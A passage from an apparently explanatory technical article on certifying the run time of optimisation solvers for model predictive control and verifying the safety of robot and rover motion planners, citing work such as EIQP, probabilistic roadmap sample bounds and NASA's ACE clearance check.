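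Schumann and He point out that recursive methods such as the Kalman filter, which estimates a state from noisy measurements, can solve some optimisation tasks in fixed time. Choosing accelerations within limits usually requires a loop, and the engineer has to show how many times the loop can repeat.

### How convexity limits the number of steps

If the car's model and limits are linear and its cost is quadratic, step 3 is a quadratic programme. It is convex if the cost never curves downwards in any direction. The simplest way to solve it is projected gradient descent, which repeats the update

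x ← P(x − ∇f(x)/L)

Here x is the sequence of accelerations, ∇f(x) is the gradient of the cost, and L is the greatest curvature of the cost in any direction. P moves the result to the nearest permitted point. If the only limits are on the accelerations, P sets any acceleration beyond its limit to that limit.

Let m be the smallest curvature, which must be above zero, and let κ = L/m. Each step then multiplies the squared distance to the optimum by at most 1 − 1/κ. With κ = 100, reducing it a thousandfold takes at most 688 steps, because 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is just below 0.001. At 10 microseconds per step, 688 steps take 6.9 milliseconds, which fits within the 12.5-millisecond period.

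For a quadratic cost, the bound is tighter. Applying one update to both the current candidate and the optimum leaves the optimum where it is. In a direction with curvature λ, the gradient step multiplies the difference between the two points by 1 − λ/L, which lies between 0 and 1 − 1/κ. If the permitted region is convex, the projection never moves two points further apart. Each update therefore multiplies the distance to the optimum, not only its square, by at most 1 − 1/κ. With κ = 100, 688 updates reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

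The limits on the accelerations turn this relative bound into an absolute one. If each of the 80 accelerations must lie between −3 and 3 metres per second squared, a search that starts with all of them at zero is at most 3 × √80 ≈ 27 away from the optimum. After 688 steps, every acceleration is within 0.027 metres per second squared of its optimal value.

The bound depends heavily on κ. With κ = 1,000, it rises to 6,905 steps, or 69 milliseconds, and the guarantee is lost. The fast gradient method adds momentum to each step, and its bound grows with √κ instead of κ. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) explains that no gradient method has better theoretical convergence, and that the fast gradient method suits small processors because it needs only addition and multiplication. *A State-Dependent Updating Period For Certified Real-Time Model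 Predictive Control* (Alamir, 2015) derives a bound for problems with more general limits and lets the time between updates vary with the vehicle's state.

### Counting the iterations of an active-set solver

Such bounds cover the worst problem with a given κ, which may be much harder than any the vehicle has to solve. For active-set solvers, engineers can calculate the exact worst case instead.

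A limit is active if the best solution lies on it, as when the car brakes as hard as it can. If the active limits were known in advance, the solver would only have to solve a set of linear equations. An active-set solver starts with a guess at which limits are active, solves the equations, adds or removes one limit, and repeats until the solution is optimal. In theory, the number of iterations can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, though it rarely does in practice.

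In *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming*, Arnström and Axehill (2020) divide the set of possible vehicle states into regions. Within a region, the solver adds and removes the same limits in the same order, so one calculation of the step count covers infinitely many states. The highest count across all regions is the worst case. They compare it with the highest count found by solving random problems for as long as the certification took. The table shows the results for one type of solver.

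| Controlled system | Limits | Regions | Certified worst case (iterations) | Highest count in random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a mass pushed along a line) | 6 | 43 | 6 | 6 |
| Inverted pendulum | 10 | 1,839 | 14 | 14 |
| DC motor | 10 | 1,865 | 14 | 10 |
| F-16 aircraft | 12 | 93,064 | 24 | 15 |

For the F-16, the highest iteration count found in over nine minutes of random testing was nine below the worst case. Arnström and Axehill also ran the solver on states from the worst regions, and it took as many iterations as certified, so the certified numbers are not overestimates.

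An iteration count does not by itself give the running time. In *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control*, Arnström, Broman and Axehill (2023) timed one problem from each region on the processor that would run the controller. For a pendulum on a cart, the slowest of the 89,149 problems took 136,809 processor cycles. A commercial tool that analyses the program without running it gave a limit about 40 times higher, so a project that relied on it might have rejected a controller that was fast enough. One million further random problems each took exactly the predicted number of cycles.

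The result holds only if the processor starts every solution in the same state, nothing interrupts the solver, and the sequence of instructions depends only on which limits the solver is currently treating as active. The number of regions also grows fast, from 2,003 with a horizon of 6 steps to 1.5 million with 14. Timing them took over two and a half hours, even after Arnström and colleagues left out about a third that could not be the slowest.

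### A drone with two milliseconds to spare

*On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC* (Wikner, Arnström and Axehill, 2026) applied this method to a 29-gram drone. The drone's controller runs 500 times per second, so it has 2 milliseconds to plan 15 steps ahead using 12 measured quantities and set the power of four motors.

They first certified a box of states that covered a test flight with some margin. The solver was too slow in parts of this box, and over a million random samples did not include the worst case. But the box also contained combinations of position, speed and tilt that the drone would probably never reach, so they fitted a tighter, rotated box to flight data. The solver's worst-case time in the new box was 1.375 milliseconds.

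Changing the controller's settings can invalidate such a result. The drone flew too low, so Wikner and colleagues reduced the penalty on motor effort from 900 to 100. The drone then held its altitude better, but the analysis found states in which the solver would miss its deadline. With a penalty of 50, the solver missed its deadline in flight, and the drone dropped below its target height. A team therefore has to repeat the certification whenever it changes the penalties, even if the solver's code stays the same.

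The 1.375-millisecond figure is strong evidence but not a strict guarantee, because the drone's operating system can interrupt the solver and the analysis did not account for the processor's limited numerical precision. A gust could also push the drone out of the certified box.

### Worst cases of gradient methods

*Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Ranjan, Park and colleagues, 2024) calculates worst cases for gradient methods and related methods. It fixes the number of steps, K, and searches for the problem on which the method is furthest from meeting the conditions for an optimum after K steps.

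Researchers can verify an optimiser with a deadline by writing its whole run as one large optimisation problem. For a quadratic cost, each gradient step is a linear equation. Cutting a value off at its limits has three cases (below the lower limit, between the limits, above the upper limit), and variables that are either 0 or 1 select the right one. The starting point and the vehicle's state are unknowns within given ranges. A general-purpose solver then maximises the remaining error over those ranges. Researchers use the same technique to verify neural networks, whose layers also alternate between linear steps and simple cut-offs.

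On a signal-processing problem with 20 unknowns, the worst-case error was about a hundredth of the bound given by the best general theory. The basic method could analyse only 15 steps in two hours. With tighter bounds on the intermediate values and other improvements, it reached 40 steps, and on a network with 63 links it reached 70. On the network, the worst-case error sometimes rose from one step to the next, so a few extra steps do not always reduce it.

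Ranjan and colleagues also analysed a quadcopter controller over 50 steps. They compared three settings of a parameter that affects how fast the solver converges, and the middle one gave the smallest worst-case error, so the method is useful for choosing a solver's settings. However, the controller planned only five steps ahead, and the drone started with nine of its 12 state variables at zero. The method is still far from covering 688 steps or every state in flight.

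### Solvers with a run time known in advance

All these calculations happen before the vehicle moves, so they assume that the problem's matrices stay the same. Many controllers for nonlinear vehicles compute a new linear model in every period, which changes κ and the regions. These controllers therefore need a bound that depends only on the problem's size.

Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025), in *EIQP*, present a solver with such a bound. It is an interior-point method, which approaches the optimum through the inside of the permitted region instead of moving along its boundary. For n constraints and a tolerance ε, it always takes exactly

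N = ⌈log((n + 1)/ε) / −log(1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1))⌉

iterations, where the outer brackets mean rounding up. With 80 constraints and a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, N is 485. Interior-point solvers in common use usually need fewer than 50 iterations, but they can fail to converge on some problems. The certainty therefore costs roughly a factor of ten in iterations.

Almost every solver lets its user set a maximum number of iterations. Wu and colleagues call this a "cheating" way to certify the run time, because the solver may stop with a good answer in one period and a poor one in the next. In EIQP, every answer reaches the same tolerance. They tested it on a controller for an F-16 with a period of 50 milliseconds:

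| Steps the controller looks ahead | Run time (ms) | Average violation of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 15 | 22.8 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 47.6 | 0.0009 |
| 25 | 86.3 | 0.0103 |

Looking 20 steps ahead meets the deadline, but Wu and colleagues recommend 10, because longer problems are numerically harder and the aircraft starts to exceed its limits slightly. They measured these times on a desktop computer with an Apple M4 chip. The iteration count would be the same on a flight computer, but each iteration would probably take longer.

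Later solvers provide the guarantee with less computation. *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (Wu, Che and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver that keeps a certified bound and runs five times faster than an earlier certified solver, for problems whose only constraints are a lower and an upper limit on each variable. *Time-Certified and Efficient NMPC via Koopman Operator* (Wu, Che and colleagues, 2026) extends this to nonlinear vehicles. The method learns a linear model from data, using many extra variables to capture the nonlinear behaviour. It adds a penalty to the objective whenever the predicted states deviate from that model, rather than forcing them to obey it. The resulting problem is convex, always has a solution and can be solved within a known number of iterations.

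However, the certificate covers only this substitute problem. The predicted states can deviate slightly from the model, which can keep them within their limits while the real vehicle exceeds them. The learned model can also be wrong. The team would have to test separately how well the controller works.

### From the algorithm to the code

When the number of iterations has a known bound, a programmer can write the main loop to run a fixed number of times, which solves the earlier problem with the coding rules. But the bound is proved for the algorithm, and the program that implements it may contain a mistake.

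An engineer can prove the program correct by writing the mathematical argument into the code as invariants, which a verification tool checks. For projected gradient descent, the loop's invariant would be that after k rounds, the squared distance to the optimum is at most 0.99ᵏ times its initial value. Cohen, Feron and Garoche have done this for C code implementing the ellipsoid method, an older algorithm that encloses the optimum in an ellipsoid that shrinks every round. The method is slow, but its proof requires little more than a formula for the ellipsoid's volume.

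*Lift, Partition, and Project* (Arnström and Axehill, 2022) warns that such proofs can be too optimistic if they ignore rounding errors. In the worst case, rounding makes an active-set solver add and remove the same constraints forever, even though it was certified to stop. Even a certified solver therefore needs an iteration limit, and the team should treat reaching that limit as a fault.

### When no solution exists

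Suppose the car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres, and another car cuts in 8 metres ahead. No sequence of accelerations can satisfy the limit at that moment, so the problem is infeasible. The solver also has to detect this before the deadline.

One remedy is to soften the limit, so that the controller may violate it but incurs a large penalty. The problem then always has a solution, and the car brakes to restore the gap as soon as it can. But the limit is no longer guaranteed, and the engineer has to set the penalty high enough that the controller won't violate the limit to make the ride smoother.

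The alternative is to keep the limit, detect the conflict and switch to a backup controller. Some active-set solvers can detect the conflict without extra computation. The solver in *imuQP* (2025) does so when a limit it needs to add contradicts those already active, for example when the new limit requires an acceleration of at least 4 and an active one holds it at 3. EIQP detects infeasibility within its fixed number of iterations. Wu and colleagues tested it on random problems with contradictory limits, and it identified all of them as infeasible. MATLAB's standard solver missed many, and the popular solver OSQP missed some even when allowed 500,000 iterations.

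It is better to avoid such situations. A controller is recursively feasible if a solution in one period guarantees one in the next. Suppose the car drives towards a parked truck at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If the controller looks only one second ahead, its problem has a solution until the truck is 17.5 metres away, the distance the car covers in one second of full braking. When the problem stops having a solution, it is already too late for the car to stop before the truck.

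A terminal constraint prevents this by restricting the state at the end of each plan. Here it would require the car to still be able to stop in time, so the remaining distance must be at least v²/10, where v is the speed at the end of the plan. In the next period, the controller can take the old plan, drop the first acceleration and add one period of full braking at the end. The new plan also satisfies the terminal constraint, so there is always at least one solution, and the car starts to brake at least 40 metres from the truck.

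The argument assumes the model is exact. On a wet road where the car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop. Engineers therefore plan for weaker braking than they expect, or tighten the limits by the largest error they allow for.

The shifted plan is also a good starting point for the optimiser. This warm start saves iterations when little has changed. In the example with κ = 100, a start ten times closer to the optimum saves 229 of the 688 steps. A warm start helps least when something unexpected happens, such as a car cutting in, so a worst-case analysis shouldn't count the saving unless it covers every possible starting point. Wikner and colleagues left warm starts out of the drone's certified solver because their tool analyses one fixed starting point. Ranjan and colleagues' method can cover a range of starting points.

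### Local optima and landing rockets

If the problem isn't convex, an optimiser can finish on time and still return a local optimum, such as the path on the wrong side of the parked truck in the earlier example. Starting from several guesses helps, but it doesn't show that the best result found is the global optimum.

If there are only a few separate options, the controller can solve a convex problem for each and compare the results. One truck gives two problems, but ten obstacles that it can pass on either side give up to 1,024. Branch-and-bound methods skip many combinations by showing that they can't beat the best answer so far, but it is hard to predict how many remain. *Reducing Combinatorial Redundancy in Mixed-Integer MPC via Ranking-Based Feasible-Set Restriction* (2026) describes a controller for reconfigurable batteries that solved half of its problems in under 219 milliseconds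 but took over a second on one in twenty. When the controller used a ranking to restrict the options it considered, the slowest problem took 105 milliseconds. Even the original controller had a usable answer in every period, but it lacked time to prove that the answer was optimal.

Engineers can sometimes restate the whole problem in convex form, and the best-known case is rocket landing. Suppose a rocket engine can't run below 30% of full thrust once lit. It can produce 30% thrust to the left or to the right, but not the point halfway between them, which is zero thrust. The set of permitted thrusts therefore has a hole in the middle and isn't convex.

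Açıkmeşe and Ploen removed the hole in the set of allowed thrusts in 2007 by adding a variable Γ. The thrust may be anything up to Γ, Γ must lie between the engine's minimum and maximum, and the fuel consumption depends on Γ instead of the thrust. This enlarged problem is convex, but it also allows thrusts below the engine's minimum. Açıkmeşe and Ploen proved that the thrust always equals Γ in the plan that uses the least fuel. The solution of the convex problem is therefore also the best solution of the original one, and a solver can find it within a known number of iterations.

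The proof applies to a simplified model of the rocket, for example one that leaves out air resistance, and extra constraints can invalidate it. For problems without such a proof, engineers often replace the curved parts of the problem with straight approximations around the current plan, solve the resulting convex problem, and repeat. They can bound the time for each round and limit the number of rounds, but the result may be only a local optimum.

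### Planners that improve their answer over time

A planner that searches discrete states has no κ to bound its run time. It can still trade quality for speed in a controlled way. Weighted A* ranks nodes by

f(n) = g(n) + w × h(n)

with a weight w of at least 1. A larger w makes the search prefer nodes that look close to the goal, so it usually finds a plan after exploring fewer of them.

If h never overestimates the remaining cost, the plan costs at most w times the optimum C. The proof is the same as for ordinary A*, except that the open node on the cheapest plan has an f of at most w × (g + h), which is at most w × C. The search therefore stops at a goal whose cost is no more than w × C. For the rover that has to photograph site A, a weight of 2 guarantees a plan of at most 12 actions, but the search finds the six-action plan because the boulders leave few alternative routes.

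An anytime planner can start with a large weight, save the first plan, and search again with smaller weights until time runs out. ARA*, a well-known example, reuses much of the earlier work in each new search. The planner can also report a limit on how far its current plan is from optimal, because the lowest value of g + h among the open nodes is never above the optimal cost. If the current plan has 27 actions and this value is 25, the plan's cost is at most 8% above optimal, which would meet a requirement of 10%.

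None of this limits how long the planner takes to find its first plan. In the earlier example with 20 switches, the shortest plan has over a million actions, and no weight helps the planner write it out faster. A larger weight also does not help when no plan exists. To meet a requirement such as "a plan within 2 seconds", the team can instead limit the size of the problem, as with the 67,200 states of the five-site rover, or give the planner a simple plan to start from, such as driving back to the charger.

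### Fixed memory

A quadratic programme has a fixed number of variables and constraints, so a programmer knows before the flight how much memory the solver needs. A discrete search has no fixed size, so the programmer has to choose a maximum number of nodes. The programmer can then divide the memory reserved at start-up into a pool of equal-sized slots, one for each node. Allocating a slot always takes the same short time, which also makes the run time easier to predict.

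The pool's size limits which problems the planner can solve. If the pool took all 196 kilobytes of the 29-gram drone's working memory, it would hold about 12,000 states at 16 bytes each. That is enough for the rover problem with two sites (8,400 states) but not with three (16,800).

When the pool is full, the planner can stop and report that it ran out of memory. Like a time-out, this doesn't mean that no plan exists. The planner can also discard the least promising nodes and continue, but it may then lose the only route to the goal. Iterative deepening tries all plans up to a certain length, then starts again with a longer limit. It stores only the current path, so it needs hardly any memory but may examine the same states many times. With four possible moves per step, there are over a billion sequences of 15 actions, even though the two-site problem has only 8,400 states.

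### When time runs out

A program can only stop at certain points, so the search deadline has to be earlier than the command deadline. In a 12.5-millisecond period, the optimiser might have to stop after 10 milliseconds, which leaves time to check the answer and send it. If it reads the clock after every 10-microsecond step, it overruns by at most one step.

The algorithm determines whether the unfinished answer is usable. Projected gradient descent keeps the accelerations within their limits after every step, so the car can apply the latest result, although that result may not be very good. The drone's solver approaches the optimum from outside the permitted region, so its intermediate results generally violate some limit. Stopping it early leaves the drone without a new command.

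The controller can then continue with the previous plan. In the car example, that plan covers 80 periods, and its terminal constraint ensures the car can still stop afterwards, provided the model is right and nothing new has appeared on the road. If the optimiser fails repeatedly, the car has to brake or use another safe fallback before the old plan ends.

A slower planner also has to allow for the vehicle's movement during the search. If a car drives at 20 metres per second and the search takes half a second, a plan that starts from the car's original position is 10 metres behind the car when the search ends. The planner should therefore start from the car's predicted position at the deadline and wait until then to hand over the plan, even if it finishes early.

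## Verifying motion planners in continuous space

The example rover moves between 100 cells, so a planner can examine all of them. A real rover can stand anywhere and face in any direction, and a robot arm can bend each joint to any angle. Motion planners describe a robot's pose as a list of numbers called a configuration. A car on flat ground needs three numbers (two for its position and one for its heading), and an arm with six joints needs six. This count is the dimension, d, of the configuration space. Even a short path contains infinitely many configurations, and the path is safe only if the robot is clear of obstacles at every one of them.

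### Roadmaps and random trees

A probabilistic roadmap (PRM) is a graph of collision-free configurations. The planner needs a number of samples n and a connection radius r:

1. Pick n configurations, usually at random, and add the start and the goal.
2. Discard every configuration in which the robot touches an obstacle.
3. Join any two that are at most r apart if the straight line between them is free.
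4. Search the graph for the shortest path from start to goal, for example with A*.

The robot can reuse the roadmap for other starts and goals until an obstacle moves. A rapidly exploring random tree (RRT) solves one problem at a time:

1. Start a tree at the robot's current configuration.
2. Draw a random configuration and find the node of the tree nearest to it.
3. Move a short step from that node towards the random configuration.
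4. If the step is free of collisions, add its end point to the tree.
5. Stop if a free straight line connects the new node to the goal. Otherwise return to step 2.

RRT keeps the first route it finds to each node, so its paths often contain detours. RRT* reconnects nearby nodes when a new node gives them a shorter route.

Engineers can verify the graph search with the methods for discrete planners. Continuous space adds two ways to fail. The samples may miss every path, and the collision check may accept a motion that hits something.

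### Promises about infinitely many samples

PRM and RRT are probabilistically complete, which means that if a path with some room on all sides exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. RRT* is also asymptotically optimal, which means the cost of its path approaches the lowest possible cost. PRM has this property too if r is large enough. Neither property gives the number of samples a given problem needs.

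Suppose the planner must pass through a gap, and can do so only if a sample lands in a region that fills 0.1% of the configuration space. The probability that n random samples all miss the region is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 samples and 0.7% for 5,000. If the region is ten times smaller, 5,000 samples all miss it in 61% of runs. The planner is probabilistically complete in both cases. To choose n, an engineer would need to know the size of the narrowest gap on the route, which is usually unknown until the planner has found a route.

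If no path exists, the planner keeps sampling until its time runs out. As *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) points out, running out of time does not prove that no path exists.

### A guarantee for a fixed number of samples

*Sample Complexity of Probabilistic Roadmaps via ε-nets* (Tsao, Solovey and Pavone, 2019) proves a guarantee for a finite PRM whose samples are spaced systematically. The paper scales the configuration space so that every coordinate runs from 0 to 1. A problem has clearance δ if some path stays at least δ away from all obstacles. The samples and connection radius are (δ, ε)-complete if, for every problem with clearance δ, the roadmap contains a path at most 1 + ε times as long as the shortest path with that clearance.

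A simplified argument shows why spacing helps. Suppose every configuration has a sample within δ/2 of it, and mark points along a path with clearance δ, each at most δ/2 from the next. Let p and q be neighbouring points, with a sample x within δ/2 of p and a sample y within δ/2 of q. Then y is at most δ/2 + δ/2 = δ from p. Both samples lie in the ball of radius δ around p, which contains no obstacle, so the straight line between them is free. The line is at most 1.5δ long, so with r = 1.5δ the roadmap contains a chain of such lines from start to goal.

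The number of samples needed to fill the space this densely grows at least as fast as (1/δ)ᵈ. The table gives the bounds that Tsao and colleagues calculated for δ = 0.1.

| Dimension | Fewest samples that could guarantee a path | Enough to guarantee a path | Enough to guarantee a path at most twice the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82 | 20,411 | 71,500 |
| 5 | 570 | 348,000 | 1.66 million |
| 6 | 4,313 | 6.41 million | 41.9 million |

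The true requirement lies between the second and third columns. Halving the clearance to 0.05 raises the 6.41 million figure to 567 million. For a five-dimensional maze with corridors 0.01 wide, any guarantee needs at least 9.2 billion samples. Tsao and colleagues conclude that PRM with classical sampling is probably unsuitable for such problems. The guarantee also doesn't apply to an ordinary PRM that draws 20,411 points at random, because random points leave larger gaps.

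The same theorem can justify a planner's refusal, because if a roadmap with enough samples contains no path, then no path with clearance δ exists. This is sufficient for a project that already requires that clearance, though the team has to convert δ from the scaled configuration space into millimetres of real distance. The theorem also assumes that the planner checks each straight line exactly, which most planners don't do.

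### The gap between collision checks

Planners usually check a motion for collisions only at intervals. Suppose a planner treats the robot as a point and checks its route every 0.5 m, and a wall fills the stretch from 0.6 to 0.8 m. The checks at 0.5 and 1.0 m both pass, and the robot drives into the wall. If a wall 0.2 m thick is placed at random across the route, the checks miss it 60% of the time. Checking every 0.2 m would catch this wall, but no fixed interval catches every collision, because a path can clip a corner over an arbitrarily short distance. A plan validator that checks at the same points would miss the same collisions.

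The remedy is to measure the clearance, or distance to the nearest obstacle, at each check. For a point robot, a straight segment of length ℓ is free if the clearances a and b at its two ends satisfy a + b > ℓ. There is no obstacle within a of one end or within b of the other, and the parts of the segment within those distances overlap and cover all of it.

In the example, the clearance is 0.1 m at the 0.5 m point and 0.2 m at the 1.0 m point. The sum, 0.3 m, is less than the segment's length of 0.5 m, so the rule does not accept the segment. The planner then halves it, checks the midpoint at 0.75 m and finds the wall. In open ground with a metre of clearance at both ends, a single test can accept a segment almost 2 m long.

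*ART-TEB* (2025) applies this rule to mobile robots with a body, replacing ℓ with an upper limit on how far the robot moves within the segment. It encloses the robot in a circle to save time, so it may reject a gap that a long, narrow robot could pass through.

An arm needs a different limit because turning the shoulder slightly can move the hand a long way. For a system with 14 joints, *Sampling-based Certified Planning with Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) calculates a constant L that limits how fast the clearance can fall as the joints turn. If a configuration has a clearance of φ, every configuration within φ/L of it is collision-free. The geometry gives L ≈ 3.4, and the program uses 6.0 to be safe, so a clearance of 6 cm covers joint movements of up to 0.01 radians, about half a degree. In half a million random trials, the clearance never fell at a rate above 1.01. An L based on those trials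 would make the planner faster, but it might be too low for movements they didn't sample, while the geometric limit holds for every movement.

### Certifying a whole path

*LARC* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks a finished trajectory for a six-joint arm. The program first treats the whole motion as one time interval. It places each link at its position halfway through the interval, then enlarges the link by the farthest it could travel in half the interval. If every enlarged link stays more than 10 mm from the obstacles, the interval passes. Otherwise the program halves the interval and tests both parts, up to nine levels deep.

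The test used 160 simulated trajectories, with a separate collision check of 158,051 individual states. The separate check found collisions in 21 trajectories, and LARC certified none of these. LARC also did not certify 27 of the other 139, including 22 of the 80 that came from a standard RRT planner. Some of these rejections may be correct, because LARC requires 10 mm of clearance and the separate check tested only for contact. A robot that drives only certified trajectories would still have had to replan in 48 of the 160 cases. The median check took 82 milliseconds.

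Other methods avoid enlarging the robot. Two convex shapes are apart exactly when a plane fits between them. *Finding and Optimizing Certified, Collision-Free Regions in Configuration Space for Robot Manipulators* (2022) gives a method for finding a plane that moves with the arm and separates the two shapes for every configuration in a region. After a change of coordinates, this becomes a matter of showing that certain polynomials are never negative. A program can prove this by writing each polynomial as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, which is always positive.

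*Certified Polyhedral Decompositions of Collision-Free Configuration Space* (2023) covers much of the free space with convex regions certified in this way. If a segment is straight in the new coordinates and both its ends lie in the same region, the whole segment is free, so the planner needs no checks along it. One region for a pair of arms includes a posture in which two parts are only 0.3 mm apart. The proof is correct for the modelled shapes, but a real arm with a slightly bent bracket could still collide, so a project would add a margin.

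*Certifying Bimanual RRT Motion Plans in a Second* (Amice, 2023) uses sums of squares to certify individual paths as collision-free, including paths from RRT and PRM. The method never accepts a path that collides in the model, and it certified a motion with 12 degrees of freedom in just over a second. The paper also shows two shelf-reaching plans that differ by at most 20 mm, one collision-free and one with slight collisions.

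### Proving that no path exists

In discrete planning, a certificate that no plan exists can be a set of states that no action leaves. The continuous version is a closed surface that separates the start from the goal and consists entirely of configurations where the robot would hit something. Any path to the goal would have to cross it.

*Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (Li and Dantam, 2024) describes a program that searches for such a surface while a PRM looks for a path. The program trains a classifier to predict which samples the PRM has connected to the start, and uses the classifier's boundary as the candidate surface. It then divides this surface into small pieces and checks them for collisions. If it finds collision-free points, it gives them to the PRM, which may use them to find a path. It then retrains the classifier. On a desktop computer with a graphics card, the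 proofs took 8 and 22 seconds on average for two scenes with five joints, and just under a minute for each of two scenes with six.

In *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026) trace the boundaries of the obstacles directly. Their program also lists which obstacles block the way, so an operator knows what to move. It took 3 to 7 seconds with four joints and 82 to 261 seconds with five, and ran out of graphics memory with six. Its result depends on the resolution. In one example, changing the setting from 0.1 to 0.3 made it miss a narrow passage and wrongly report that no path existed.

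Rath and colleagues assumed that their test problems were unsolvable because a PRM had found no solution in 30 minutes. They had no exact proof, so the tests depend on the kind of time-out that the method is meant to replace.

The two kinds of certificate also require opposite approximations of the robot's shape. To certify a path, the model must be at least as large as the real robot. To prove that no path exists, it must be no larger than the robot. An enlarged model may not fit through a passage that the real robot can, so using it for both purposes can produce false reports that no path exists.

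### Verified planners for road vehicles

A car can't move sideways, so it can't follow every collision-free line. In *A Formally Verified Motion Planner for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Rizaldi, Immler and colleagues used Isabelle to verify a planner that joins manoeuvres from a fixed library. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verification methods for robots, explains that engineers verify each manoeuvre in such a library by reachability analysis, which calculates every state the vehicle could reach during the manoeuvre.

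Two manoeuvres can be joined if every state in which the first can end is a permitted starting state for the second. For example, if a lane change can leave the car up to 0.3 m from the centre of the lane, but engineers verified the next manoeuvre only for starts within 0.2 m, the planner must not join the two. The planner searches a finite set of combinations, so the methods for discrete planners apply again. However, it can use only the manoeuvres in its library, so it may find no plan where a slightly different turn would have worked.

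The Isabelle proof covers rounding errors as well as the logic of the plan. Researchers have also used Isabelle to state requirements precisely. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a formal version of some German traffic rules for overtaking.

### How Perseverance checks its paths

ENav, the path planner on NASA's Perseverance rover, checks for hazards up to 15 metres ahead. It chooses from a fixed tree of arcs and turns that contains hundreds of candidate paths, according to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. ENav ranks these paths by estimated driving time and checks the most promising ones for safety.

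The check must predict how a rover with six wheels and a jointed suspension will settle on rough ground. An exact prediction takes repeated numerical calculation, which is too slow for the rover's processor. Otsu, Matheron and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, present the algorithm that ENav uses instead, called ACE. For each pose it tests along a path, ACE does the following:

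1. It draws a box on the ground around each wheel, large enough to contain the wheel's footprint however the body tilts and the suspension moves.
2. It finds the lowest and highest terrain in each box.
3. It calculates the worst-case tilt, suspension angles and body height. The three wheels on one side have eight combinations of lowest and highest positions, and these are enough because the suspension's response has no peaks or dips in between.
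4. It rejects the pose if the worst case breaks a limit, such as the minimum gap between the rover's belly and the highest ground beneath it.

One check typically takes 10 to 15 milliseconds on the type of processor Perseverance carries, and the amount of calculation is the same on any terrain. The result can be pessimistic. In one simulation, a bound on the pitch angle reached about 10 degrees when the true angle was about 1 degree. This typically happens when a large rock lies in a wheel's box but the wheel doesn't drive over it.

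To measure this drawback, Otsu and colleagues simulated 20-metre drives using three safety checks with the same path search. The older check, based on the one in earlier Mars rovers, expands every obstacle by the rover's radius, so the rover can never straddle a rock. The ideal check uses the rover's exact pose.

| Ground covered by rocks | Older check | ACE | Ideal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% of drives succeed, 33% extra distance | At least 95% succeed, almost no extra distance | All succeed, almost no extra distance |
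| 15% | None succeed | At least 95% succeed, 12% extra distance | All succeed, almost no extra distance |
| 20% | None succeed | Far fewer succeed, 33% extra distance | All succeed, 3% extra distance |

ACE therefore rejects many safe paths on the rockiest ground, though far fewer than the older check does. Rocks usually cover less than 15% of the ground at Perseverance's landing site, so these rejections are tolerable there. The experiment used only 20 maps for each level of rock cover, all on otherwise flat ground.

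The worst-case calculation is only as accurate as the height map. During 130 metres of driving with a test rover on Earth, errors in the stereo images put the true state outside ACE's bounds in 1.3% of samples, by up to 12 mm for the belly clearance. Adding a 15 mm margin to the terrain heights removed all the violations on those drives but made ACE more conservative.

More than 90% of Perseverance's journey has relied on autonomous driving, JPL researcher Hiro Ono said in a NASA statement quoted in Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that a software update improved the rover's autonomous navigation for the steep, fractured slopes of the Jezero Crater rim. The 90% figure shows that the planner is useful despite ACE's conservatism, but it can't show how many safe paths ACE rejected, because the rover never drove them.

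### From the path to the motion

A certificate for a path covers the robot's real motion only if the robot stays within the certified region, as *SCOPE* (2026) states for flying robots. If an optimiser then smooths the path and penalises leaving the region without forbidding it, the planner has to check the smoothed path again.

Suppose a robot 0.8 m wide drives through a doorway 1.2 m wide, which leaves 0.2 m on each side. If it strays up to 0.1 m from its path and misjudges its position by up to 0.06 m, it still has 0.04 m to spare. If the position error grows to 0.11 m, the same path is no longer safe.

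Engineers can calculate how far the robot could stray from its path (the tracking error) before it moves, and the planner then keeps at least that far from obstacles. *Planning to Stop* (2026) cites two methods for this calculation, FaSTrack and funnel libraries. If the limits on wind or wheel slip are unknown, the calculation may have to use probabilities. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) computes regions in advance that contain the error with at least a chosen probability at each time step, then checks whether they touch an obstacle when placed around the path. A probability per step can be misleading, though, because even at 99.9% for each of 100 steps, the chance of leaving the regions at some point could be as high as 10%.

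Localisation error, the difference between a robot's actual and estimated positions, can grow during a drive. It matters little for rocks in view, because the cameras measure them relative to the rover, but it matters more for hazards located on images from orbit, such as sand traps and boulder fields. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* describes a demonstration in which an AI model identified such hazards. *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars* describes the rover's newer ability to work out its own position.

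Verifying that a planner avoids moving obstacles requires a model of what they might do. *Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Gu, 2022) plans routes around fixed obstacles first and verifies the avoidance of moving ones, such as pedestrians, separately. The full model combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, and no algorithm can settle every question about it, so Gu replaces it with a simpler model that advances in time steps and allows everything the original does, and possibly more. If a model checker finds no collision in the simpler model, the original has none either, but any collision it finds may be a false alarm. Gu applied the methods to an autonomous quarry.

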